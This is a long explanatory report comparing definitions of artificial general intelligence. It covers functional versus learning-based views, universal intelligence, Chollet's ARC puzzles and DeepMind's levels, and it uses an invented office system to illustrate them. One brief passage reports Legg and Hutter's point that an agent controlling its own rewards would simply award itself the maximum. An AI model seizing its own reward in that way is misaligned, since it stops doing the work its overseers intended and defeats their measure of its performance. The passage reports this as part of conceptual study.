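# Functional AGI and full AGI: competing definitions of general intelligence

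## Where the term AGI came from and what the two camps mean by it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability, unlike a program that does only one kind of task well. People disagree about what else a system needs to qualify. Many researchers want a machine that can learn things nobody prepared it for and apply what it learned in one field to another, while many companies and investors want to know whether it does valuable work. So two people can agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. The argument intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra and its president welcomed reporters to the age of AGI.

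### How the field got its name

The people who founded AI research in the 1950s hoped to reproduce human intelligence as a whole, before the term AGI existed. That proved very hard, and most of their successors turned to what researchers now call narrow AI, meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or proving theorems. These programs can be excellent in their area but are useless outside it.

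The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Gubrud (1997) used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, where he was worried about an arms race. He meant AI systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included managing a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He didn't require the machines to be conscious or to resemble a brain inside, as long as they could replace human brains at work.

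The definition combines an ability (reasoning with general knowledge) with a use (doing work in place of people). Gubrud treated the two as belonging together, and in 1997 it would have been hard to imagine a machine that could run a factory but couldn't learn anything new on the job. Much of today's disagreement is about machines that have one without the other.

Around 2002, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about attempts to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that the provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought was too controversial. He explained to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the problem was that narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once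 worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but nobody came up with anything better.

*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter written for the book, already uses "AGI" throughout, but the notice above the text still gives the forthcoming volume's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel dates the finished book to 2005, though bibliographies list it as Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial general intelligence*. Around 2005, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Gubrud joined an online discussion to say that he had used the term in 1997. Legg later recalled the group's reaction as, roughly, "who are you?"

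The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a rival term, "strong AI", to which Goertzel had two objections. The first was that its opposite would be "weak AI", an odd and slightly insulting name for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion. The second was that philosophers also used "strong AI" to mean that a system which behaves as if it had a mind really has one, a thesis John Searle had named in order to attack it. Using the term "AGI" does not imply a position on that thesis.

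The term was also a recruiting tool. Goertzel openly says he wanted money and collaborators for his own projects. At the first AGI workshop, held in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, he realised how many AI researchers had similar ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. The annual conferences that followed from 2008 were open to every approach, from logic to neural networks. A label covering such varied work had to stay loose, which may be part of why it came without a strict definition. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody is entirely clear about what "intelligence" means. Legg had co-written a paper that collected more than seventy definitions of the word.

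### Breadth, tests and surrounding software

Some of the disagreement about AGI comes from confusing generality with performance. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. A pocket calculator beats any human at long division but can do almost nothing else. The first large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, would attempt nearly anything a user could put into words, often badly. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses these examples to show that generality and level of intelligence are independent dimensions.

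People who ignore the difference end up with very different thresholds. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language, because the set of things you could ask a model to do then became open-ended. This claim is coherent, but it concerns only generality and makes AGI a much smaller event than most people have in mind. At the other extreme, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the Marine Corps University, uses AGI as another word for superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours in every domain that matters. Voss had set a different threshold. He described generality as a continuum, from hard-wired responses through the flexibility of a dog to human learning, and his own project aimed at roughly the animal level. He also thought that breadth weakens performance on individual tasks. Other things being equal, he argued, Deep Blue would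 not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it learn languages, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

So "human-level" is an extra condition which somebody has to add to "general", and "human-level" itself needs a choice of humans to compare with.

A second source of confusion is the gap between a concept and its operational definition, which specifies the observation or measurement that decides whether the term applies. The best-known example in AI is the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a program, which passes if it can convincingly pretend to be a person. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their book, consider passing sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. A highly intelligent program without a body might still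 give itself away if the conversation turned to having the flu. They add that humans would fail the reverse test of posing as a pocket calculator, because they'd take too long to answer.

Others doubt that passing the test is sufficient. Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and so produces fluent replies without understanding a word. If that argument works, a system can pass the test and lack what it was meant to detect. Whether or not he is right, a test can pass systems that lack the quality it is meant to detect and fail systems that have it. Nobody can check a claim to have built AGI without an operational definition, but anyone who uses one still has to argue that the measurement is good evidence for the concept.

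Anyone who calls a system AGI also has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model plus everything around it. A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A harness is the software around it that feeds the model its inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A model alone can suggest a correction to a faulty computer program, but with a harness that runs the program, returns the error message and logs what has failed, it can keep working until the program runs. A speaker at the World Science Festival claimed that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from something other than scale, and pointed to the harness, which he described as classical AI built from loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. That may overstate the harness's role, but its effect can be very large. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same set of problems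 could differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface.

### Two families of definition

Academic definitions of AGI describe an ability to learn and to cope with novelty. Pennachin and Goertzel say an AGI should be able to solve problems without being restricted to one domain, in the sense that a human can. They think it will most probably be especially efficient in some domains, and that it should be able to use its general and specialised abilities together. It should also learn from its environment, from teachers and from other systems, get better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them, and operate autonomously. By this standard the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, was not general, because it could solve puzzles but did not learn. Voss defines a generally intelligent system by its capacity to acquire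 and improve skills, however few it has at the moment.

The recurring requirements in this family are transfer (using what was learned in one domain to do better in another), success on new problems, and autonomy. Researchers within it disagree about plenty. Pennachin and Goertzel admit that their list may lean too heavily on human beings, whose intelligence is less general than it looks. Most people are poor at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same task comes in a familiar social setting. Agüera y Arcas would say that language models met the requirement for generality years ago, since they do things nobody directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the entire internet first. It would have read far less than we have and would learn better from it. Bach thinks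 the amount of experience behind a skill matters, and that a long list of skills can't make up for needing too much of it. Legg now grades systems against the range of what people can do.

A system is functional AGI if it gets enough done in practice, regardless of how it works internally. "Enough" might mean the amount of work completed or the money the work is worth, or it might mean that users rely on the system and hand it whole tasks without supervising every step. OpenAI's founding definition is functional because it refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The investment firms Sequoia and NFX also used the term in this sense in 2026, with Sequoia defining AGI as an AI that can figure things out. This approach is appealing because an employer judges a new accountant by the accounts, without a theory of the accountant's mind, and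 it isn't obvious why software should be held to a stricter standard. But a system may succeed either because it can learn whatever a job requires or because its makers had already trained it on nearly everything the job contains, and the finished accounts may look the same in both cases.

"Functional" here means judged by results. It is unrelated to functionalism, the theory in the philosophy of mind that a mental state such as a belief or a pain is defined by its causal role, meaning its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other mental states. A functionalist could conclude that a machine with excellent results lacks the inner organisation needed for a mind. Someone who calls a machine functional AGI takes no position on whether it has that organisation.

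The phrase "full AGI" has no fixed meaning. Legg gives it a narrow sense within his own scheme of levels, and this report names him whenever it uses that sense. Otherwise, full AGI here means a system that meets the academic standard of carrying learning across domains and solving new problems on its own. The word "full" can mislead because it makes functional AGI sound like an incomplete version of full AGI. A machine that could learn anything, but only as fast as a six-year-old, could reasonably be called full AGI even though few employers would have a use for it.

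The reverse case causes most of the trouble. In an invented example, an insurance company installs a system called Ledger, whose training ended in January and whose network hasn't changed since. Ledger answers claims letters, drafts contracts, reconciles the accounts and writes the code for the monthly reports, all better than the staff did, and managers give it a week's work at a time. In March the company begins to insure delivery drones under rules it has just written. A claims handler spends a morning explaining the rules, and Ledger applies them perfectly until the session closes. The next morning it has retained nothing, and the handler has to explain them again. After two hundred drone claims, a human trainee would have learned to notice which ones seem suspicious, but Ledger treats the two hundredth exactly as it treated the first.

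Ledger is AGI, or close to it, on a functional definition, because it does the work of an entire office and the company depends on it. It isn't AGI on an academic definition, because it has gained no lasting skills since it arrived in January. The company can put the drone rules in a file that the harness loads every morning, and Ledger will then handle drones too. The manager will consider the problem solved, but a researcher who agrees with Voss will answer that the claims handler worked out what's in the file and that the network reading it hasn't changed since January.

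## General intelligence as the ability to learn new things

A researcher who refuses to call Ledger AGI because it doesn't learn still has to define the ability to learn and explain how one machine could have more of it than another. This section compares four academic answers. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote theirs as an equation in 2007. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wrote a rival equation in 2019. Pei Wang, who builds reasoning systems at Temple University, and Ben Goertzel each put theirs into a sentence. None of them would call a machine intelligent for doing one thing well, but they otherwise agree on less than you might expect.

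### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent learns its goal from the reward, because the definition has to cover agents that don't understand language. Animal trainers use treats for the same reason. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice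 after a while and change its guess.

The agent's score is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Nothing depends on how the agent works inside.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and returns the probability of each possible observation and reward.
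- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could work out and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost never has a description much shorter than itself.
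- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The restriction to computable environments still allows for chance, since a program can compute the probabilities of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result.

Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment at one point because they didn't want a definition with an adjustable setting for how much to value long-run reward. Without a cap, the better agent can depend on that setting. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 points every turn, while another explores for eighty turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every turn. The first leads by 90 points to 36 after a hundred turns, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after a thousand. With the cap, the balance between early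 and late rewards is set within each environment.

They weight environments by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that you should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a polynomial can fit all four numbers and give 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns should score higher on average, and the weights ensure that it does.

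To illustrate the effect of the weights, suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist earns 0.6 in each, while a specialist earns a perfect 1 in the simplest and nothing in the other two.

| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's share | Specialist's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.01875 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.00059 | 0 |
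| Total | 0.282 | 0.169 | 0.25 |

The specialist scores well above the generalist, which is an odd result for a measure of general intelligence. The simplest environment has almost 89 percent of the total weight, so the generalist would have to score about 0.89 in every environment to match the specialist. An agent that mastered both harder environments but failed the simplest one would score only 0.032.

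Part of this comes from having only three environments. The actual sum covers infinitely many, and a specialist can never score more than the weight of its own environment, while a generalist gains a little from all the others. There can also be many more ten-bit environments than two-bit ones, so the complex ones may matter together even though each adds very little. But the measure deliberately gives simple environments more weight. An agent must do well in them to get a high score, and excelling in a single complex environment adds almost nothing.

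### Nobody can compute the score, and it depends on the machine

To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever without producing anything. No general method can identify which ones do. So no program can compute K for every environment, and nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter accept this, but reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity at all, though nobody could check for every possible regularity. In practice, people run many statistical checks. If you instead defined randomness as passing those particular checks, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think the same is true of intelligence, so it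 makes sense to keep the ideal definition and improve the tests.

Legg and Hutter's reply is good but limited, and they do sketch a test. It could generate random programs that describe environments, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. K could be replaced with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo had already built a similar test, the C-Test, from letter puzzles. In it, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences have higher numbers. Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-Test was that the test taker only watches a pattern and never acts on anything.

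A worse problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in the technical version on a reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed amount, the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a limited change in K can change scores a lot. In the example with three environments, a second machine might need only 2 bits for the environment that needed 10 before, and 10 bits for the one that needed 2. The generalist would still score 0.169, but the specialist's score would drop from 0.25 to 0.001, even though neither agent has changed.

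Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple reference machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect could be without that restriction. They focused on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, it has the highest possible universal intelligence if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine.

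The argument starts, roughly, with any computable policy, such as never pressing a button. For that policy, one can define a trap environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture of all environments until the agent presses a button, then gives zero reward forever. One can also choose a reference machine on which this trap has a very short program. An AIXI that uses this machine begins with, say, 99 percent confidence that it is in the trap. Its expected reward from pressing a button is then below 0.01, so it presses nothing whenever it expects more reward than that from not pressing. It never finds out that it is wrong, because the trap and the ordinary world look identical to an agent that presses nothing.

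Any computable policy, however poor, can therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine, while an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is entirely subjective. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent can beat it in one environment without losing to it in another. A year later, Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart.

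One way to try to repair the definition is to make AIXI explore more, so that it tries the button anyway. This may well improve AIXI as an agent, but it doesn't help the score, because an exploring agent measured on the machine with the trap would fall into it. Another is to allow only natural machines. This seems reasonable, since nobody would choose the trap machine except as a counterexample, but it requires a definition of "natural". Requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on a standard one still leaves the choice of standard open. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this objection and contrasts agents with pure predictors. A program that only predicts a sequence makes a limited number of extra mistakes on a strange reference machine, because the sequence keeps correcting it. An agent has no such guarantee, because its own choices determine what evidence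 it sees.

The equation can help compare very different agents on ordinary machines, such as a chess program and a flexible learner, but it can't determine which of two capable systems is more intelligent.

### What a score costs

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also points out that you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system, which began with considerable knowledge about roads, would do much better than AIXI on Earth but worse in environments unrelated to driving. An agent's universal intelligence does not depend on where such knowledge came from. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table of answers prepared in advance.

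Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from the process that produces it. A developer can make a system highly skilled at a fixed task by building in the solution or by supplying training examples that cover nearly every case. ARC Prize, which runs competitions on Chollet's puzzles, describes this as a way to "buy" skill and says that it hides how well the system generalises by itself. A high score at chess or on medical exams therefore shows that a system has the skill, but not how much of that skill came from its own ability to generalise.

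So Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and takes three further quantities into account. In a simplified form:

intelligence ≈ the average, over the tasks in scope, of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already has when it starts on a task. Experience is the useful information it receives while practising. Generalization difficulty is how much the situations in the final test differ from those in practice. Chollet measures all three through the lengths of shortest programs, much as Legg and Hutter measure complexity. Priors are large, for instance, if the system starts with most of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalization difficulty is high if the shortest program that fits the practice cases would be little help in writing one that works in the test.

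Two hypothetical systems both reach a perfect skill of 1 on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.5. The first has priors of 0.2 and needs 0.3 units of experience, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has the same priors but needs 4.8 units of experience, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. Both would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. If the test only repeats the practice cases, the generalization difficulty is zero and both systems score zero, however good their answers are.

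Nobody can compute the full formula exactly either, since it uses shortest programs. It would be hard to apply even roughly to a large AI model, because you'd have to know how much of each solution was in the training data. To get around this, Chollet designed tasks that keep the denominator small. These tasks make up the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the largest shape might change colour and every other shape disappear.

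The design of the puzzles follows from the formula. They fix the priors by requiring no language or facts about the world, only things Chollet thought people have from birth or soon after, such as the idea of an object, counting small numbers, simple geometry, and the idea that something may be moving towards a goal. Each puzzle comes with only about three examples, which leaves little room for practice. Each also has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much with new ones. People find the puzzles easy, so it is harder to blame a machine's failure on the difficulty of the task.

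A developer can still train a system on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand, or let it try enormous numbers of candidate rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, reports that systems beat the first version of Chollet's test by using a lot of computing power. Chollet's group responded with a harder second version, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on its hidden puzzles. In 2026 the group released a third version, in which the system has to explore interactive games.

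There is some evidence that accuracy alone does not capture what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and took this as support for his theory. The finding supports him only partly, because the survey compares cost and performance, while the denominator of Chollet's formula contains knowledge and data. A system that is expensive to run could still have learned a puzzle's rule from three examples.

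Other critics question the definition more than the puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, is favorable to his definition but questions whether everything people mean by "intelligence" comes down to acquiring skills efficiently. It grants that efficient learning is at least one manifestation of intelligence, which seems right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical concern that the definition, when applied through ARC, could end up measuring how good a system is at one kind of abstract puzzle. Chollet could answer, as Legg and Hutter did, that a bad test doesn't refute a definition, but if ARC is a bad test, a high score on it doesn't establish general intelligence.

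### Wang, Goertzel and the question of limits

Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". He means that the system has fixed memory and computing power, and that new tasks can arrive at any moment, must be handled promptly, and may involve content it has never encountered. The system can't consider every possibility or look everything up, so it has to decide what to think about and for how long, act on conclusions that may be wrong, and revise them later.

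Legg and Hutter say that mentioning limited resources, as Wang's definition and a few similar ones do, is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the condition adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to call machines built with it unintelligent because they had ample resources. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a person because its brain is smaller.

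The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by hardware, but I don't think Wang's definition does that. It concerns which problem an intelligent system solves. AIXI never has to choose which of two thoughts to pursue, because it has time for both. It would therefore not be intelligent at all by Wang's definition, even though it is the best possible agent by Legg and Hutter's. That sounds absurd if you only care about results, but less so if you want to know what it takes to build a mind that runs on real hardware.

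The rat argument also weakens Chollet's definition only slightly, because his notion of efficiency concerns data and built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter say that their own measure favours agents that learn quickly from data, since slow learners miss rewards in the meantime. But they start counting when the test begins, whereas Chollet also counts what went into the system beforehand.

Goertzel's short definition of intelligence is "achieving complex goals in complex environments". Legg and Hutter thought it was largely compatible with theirs, partly because Goertzel had claimed that a system he was building could do arbitrarily well by a closely related standard if it had enough resources. But Goertzel asks for complexity, while they ask for a wide range of environments and give the most weight to the simplest ones. They also explain why his definition needs complex goals as well as complex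 environments. In an extremely complicated world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, an agent that does nothing would succeed.

### A chess engine, a person and a language model

In Legg and Hutter's equation, Deep Blue, the chess computer from the previous section, earns a high reward in one environment with a tiny weight and almost none elsewhere. They compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. This learner takes the action with the best record 90 percent of the time and a random action otherwise. They rank it above Deep Blue, although it would be hopeless at chess, because it picks up at least some regularity in almost any environment. They also say that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

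Chollet would reach the same verdict because Deep Blue's skill came largely from its programmers. Some later engines learned by playing millions of games against themselves, so their skill came mostly from experience rather than priors, but a person learns to play decently after far fewer games. A chess engine meets Wang's requirement of working with limited resources rather well, since it has to choose a move before its clock runs out, but it fails his requirement of adaptation. Goertzel's definition is the easiest for it to meet, because winning at chess is arguably a complex goal in a complex environment. That definition excludes Deep Blue only if the plurals "goals" and "environments" are read as requiring more than one of each. The longer list he wrote with Pennachin excludes systems restricted to one domain.

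A person easily passes three of the tests. People are always short of time and knowledge, so they fit Wang's definition, and they meet another by pursuing complicated goals. ARC Prize, which follows Chollet, uses people as the standard, defining AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. But Legg and Hutter say that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and that it's difficult to know without experiments. A person would notice the pattern in a very simple environment, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and most computable environments look nothing like that.

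Their main disagreement is about a language model that has read most of the internet. Nobody has calculated such a model's universal intelligence, but it would probably do well in many simple environments, since models of this kind can often pick up a rule from a few examples in their input. Legg and Hutter's definition does not penalize the model for what it has read. But the reading would help its score only to a limited extent, because knowledge of law and French history is useful only in environments that resemble Earth, which are complex and therefore have small weights.

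For Chollet, the main difficulty is the amount of text the model was trained on. If that text included many questions like the medical question it is asked, a correct answer is weak evidence of intelligence. Stronger evidence would be the model learning, from a handful of examples, a task that its developers had not anticipated and its training had not prepared it for. His definition therefore leaves open whether the model is generally intelligent, but it makes most of the impressive evidence irrelevant, and only a small set of unusual tests can settle the question.

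Kriuk (2026) sets a stricter standard in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*. He agrees that large models can do an enormous range of tasks, including ones they weren't trained for, but he thinks people still do much of the adapting. Someone has to write the prompt, choose the documents the model should consult, and decide how to train it further. The human, he says, "has been moved, not removed". He also objects that a large language model can't change its own structure when a problem would suit a different kind of program. The first objection is partly fair, but new employees need instructions too, and people don't usually see that as a failure of intelligence. The second seems weaker, because a model with a suitable harness can write the other program and run it.

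Wang's definition gives the most awkward result for a model like Ledger, which adapted to the drone rules only until the session closed. The systems Wang designs have no separate training period, and whatever happens to them becomes part of what they know. One could say that Ledger is intelligent within each session, but that isn't really what Wang meant. Ledger does meet Goertzel's one-sentence definition, taken alone, because it achieves complicated goals in a complicated office.

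### How much transfer and autonomy each one requires

None of the four definitions asks for exactly what full AGI requires: transfer, and a system that solves new problems on its own.

Universal intelligence largely covers solving new problems. The agent enters each environment without knowing the rules and gets no help, so it has to work out what to do from its observations and rewards. The measure does not separately require transfer. An agent that reuses what it has learned could get the same score as one that does equally well across environments because it contains many unrelated tricks.

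Chollet's definition is the strictest about novelty, since it gives no credit where the test only repeats what came before. It also, in a sense, penalises people for having learned something useful earlier. Suppose an engineer learns about bridges quickly because she already understands boats. Whatever part of the solution she already knows counts as priors, which lower her score on that task. The formula therefore favours people who achieve a lot starting from little. That makes sense if the aim is to isolate raw learning ability, but an employer or university would normally count her knowledge of boats in her favour.

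Wang's definition comes closest to requiring learning that lasts. A system that is always short of knowledge has good reason to use anything it has learned in any setting, so his conditions imply transfer without naming it. His definition also requires a kind of autonomy that the others omit, because the system has to manage its own attention. It doesn't include a measure of how much adaptation is enough. Goertzel's sentence mentions neither transfer nor autonomy, although the longer list with Pennachin includes both.

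"On its own" can also mean that a system finds its own problems, and all four are vague about this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that Chollet never says whether intelligence requires more than solving the tasks people set. Legg and Hutter do give a reason for leaving the choice of goals outside the agent. They point out that a perfect agent with complete control over its own rewards would give itself the maximum all the time, and they suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

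## General intelligence as matching the range of human abilities

Legg and Hutter's equation makes no reference to people, and they admitted that a person might not score very well on it. Other researchers start from people, the only known example of general intelligence, and call a machine generally intelligent when it can do what people can do. They then have to decide which people it must match, in which abilities, and how many failures to allow. Their answers differ enough that the same machine can meet one definition and fail another.

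### Levels of AGI

Legg co-wrote the best-known scheme of this kind, which came from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems on a grid of generality and performance, instead of drawing a single line between AGI and everything else. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels.

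| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | | A calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
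| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues place a general system at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was at the lower Emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics, so they classed it as Emerging AGI. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that they gave the models of 2025 the same rating.

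The comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose ten adults in a hundred speak Spanish, and a system translates Spanish better than four of those ten. The system is better than 94 of the hundred, but it falls short of Competent because it beats only 40 percent of the people who can do the task. This comparison group makes sense if you want to know whether the system could replace a translator, because employers hire translators from among people who speak the language.

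Comparing a system with people skilled at each task also makes the standard higher than it looks. A good accountant outperforms the median accountant at accounting but falls far short of the median translator at translating and the median lawyer at law. If the list of tasks covers enough professions, no living person qualifies as a Competent general intelligence. Morris and colleagues accept that people can be generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 percent. They leave the exact share and the list of tasks to later research, so their operational definition is incomplete.

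They say a tester can show that a system isn't AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Testers should keep adding new tasks, since nobody can list in advance everything a general intelligence could do.

This definition isn't purely functional either, although it ignores how a system works inside. Morris and colleagues want the tests to cover learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people think. They argue that learning is essential to generality because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use. Ledger, the insurance system that forgets its lessons overnight, is therefore a difficult case for them. It may be Expert at most of the office's tasks, but they don't settle whether a system that fails at learning can still earn a level by doing well at enough other things.

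Autonomy has its own scale, again from 0 to 5. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like an app that translates a sign. At level 2 it is a consultant, at level 3 a collaborator, at level 4 an expert that leads the work, and at level 5 an agent that acts without continuous supervision. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but the owner can choose not to use them. A hospital could buy an Expert AGI and let it give an opinion only when a doctor asks. The system would still be an AGI, because Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do rather than how people deploy it.

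### Legg's three tiers

Legg later described a simpler scale in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The AI news site The Decoder summarises it in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle "the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform". Full AGI, in Legg's sense, covers "the entire range of human cognition", including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Above both is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which in the grid he helped write means outperforming every human at a wide range of tasks.

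His test has two parts. The system must first pass all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for a weakness, and if they find none, the system qualifies as generally intelligent. Developers would find it hard to prepare a system for the second part because the teams choose their questions after studying it. A hostile team could quickly find a weakness in any person too, so a failure should presumably count only if most people would have succeeded.

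If an examiner taught Ledger the drone rules on Monday, it wouldn't remember any of them on Tuesday. Most people would remember some, so Ledger isn't even minimal AGI, although it does office work better than the staff did.

Legg's definition of full AGI requires more than any person can do, because one machine would have to match the best physicists and the best composers. A machine that learned only as fast as a six-year-old could be full AGI in the academic sense and still be years away from meeting Legg's definition.

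### Ten domains and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the abilities that Morris and colleagues had left unspecified. It defines AGI as a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over decades to describe how people differ in intelligence.

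The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results rise and fall together. Psychologists give many tests to many people. If those who do well on one kind of puzzle also tend to do well on several others, the puzzles probably draw on a common ability. People who are good in one broad area also tend to be good in the rest, and psychologists call this shared part *g*, for general intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the resulting hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. One version of the theory, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, lists sixteen broad abilities.

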